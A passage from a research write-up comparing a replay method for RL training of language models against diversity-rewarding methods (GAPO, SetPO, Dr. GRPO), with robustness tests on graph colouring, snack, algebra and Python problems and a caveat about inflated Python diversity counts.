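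Replay also did better on average than two methods that reward variety within each group. Adding replay to MaxRL raised average diversity by 0.32 over Dr. GRPO. The gain was 0.23 for GAPO, which adjusts rewards according to how often each solution appears, and 0.07 for SetPO, which rewards a response for adding to the variety of its group. GAPO was the best of the three on the snack problems. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune the competing methods for this benchmark, so the ranking could change. Most of their comparisons use five training runs per method, which makes them statistically stronger than the NoveltyBench comparisons above.

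To test whether the extra solutions were useful, they took several correct answers to a problem and then withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. Given four correct answers, models trained with replay were about 20 percentage points more likely than those trained with Dr. GRPO to have one that still worked on graph colouring, and about 10 points more likely on the snack problems, with almost no difference on algebra. Some of the variety in Python was less meaningful, because the program counted the two halves of a factor pair, such as 3 and 8 for 24, as separate solutions. Merging them cut replay's gain in distinct answers from 0.43 to 0.08 at the second difficulty level and to zero at the third.

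None of these experiments involved human preferences. To use replay for stories or advice, a developer would need a classifier like Darling's to recognize new answers and a judge, fallible like EliteReplay's, to decide which are good enough to store.
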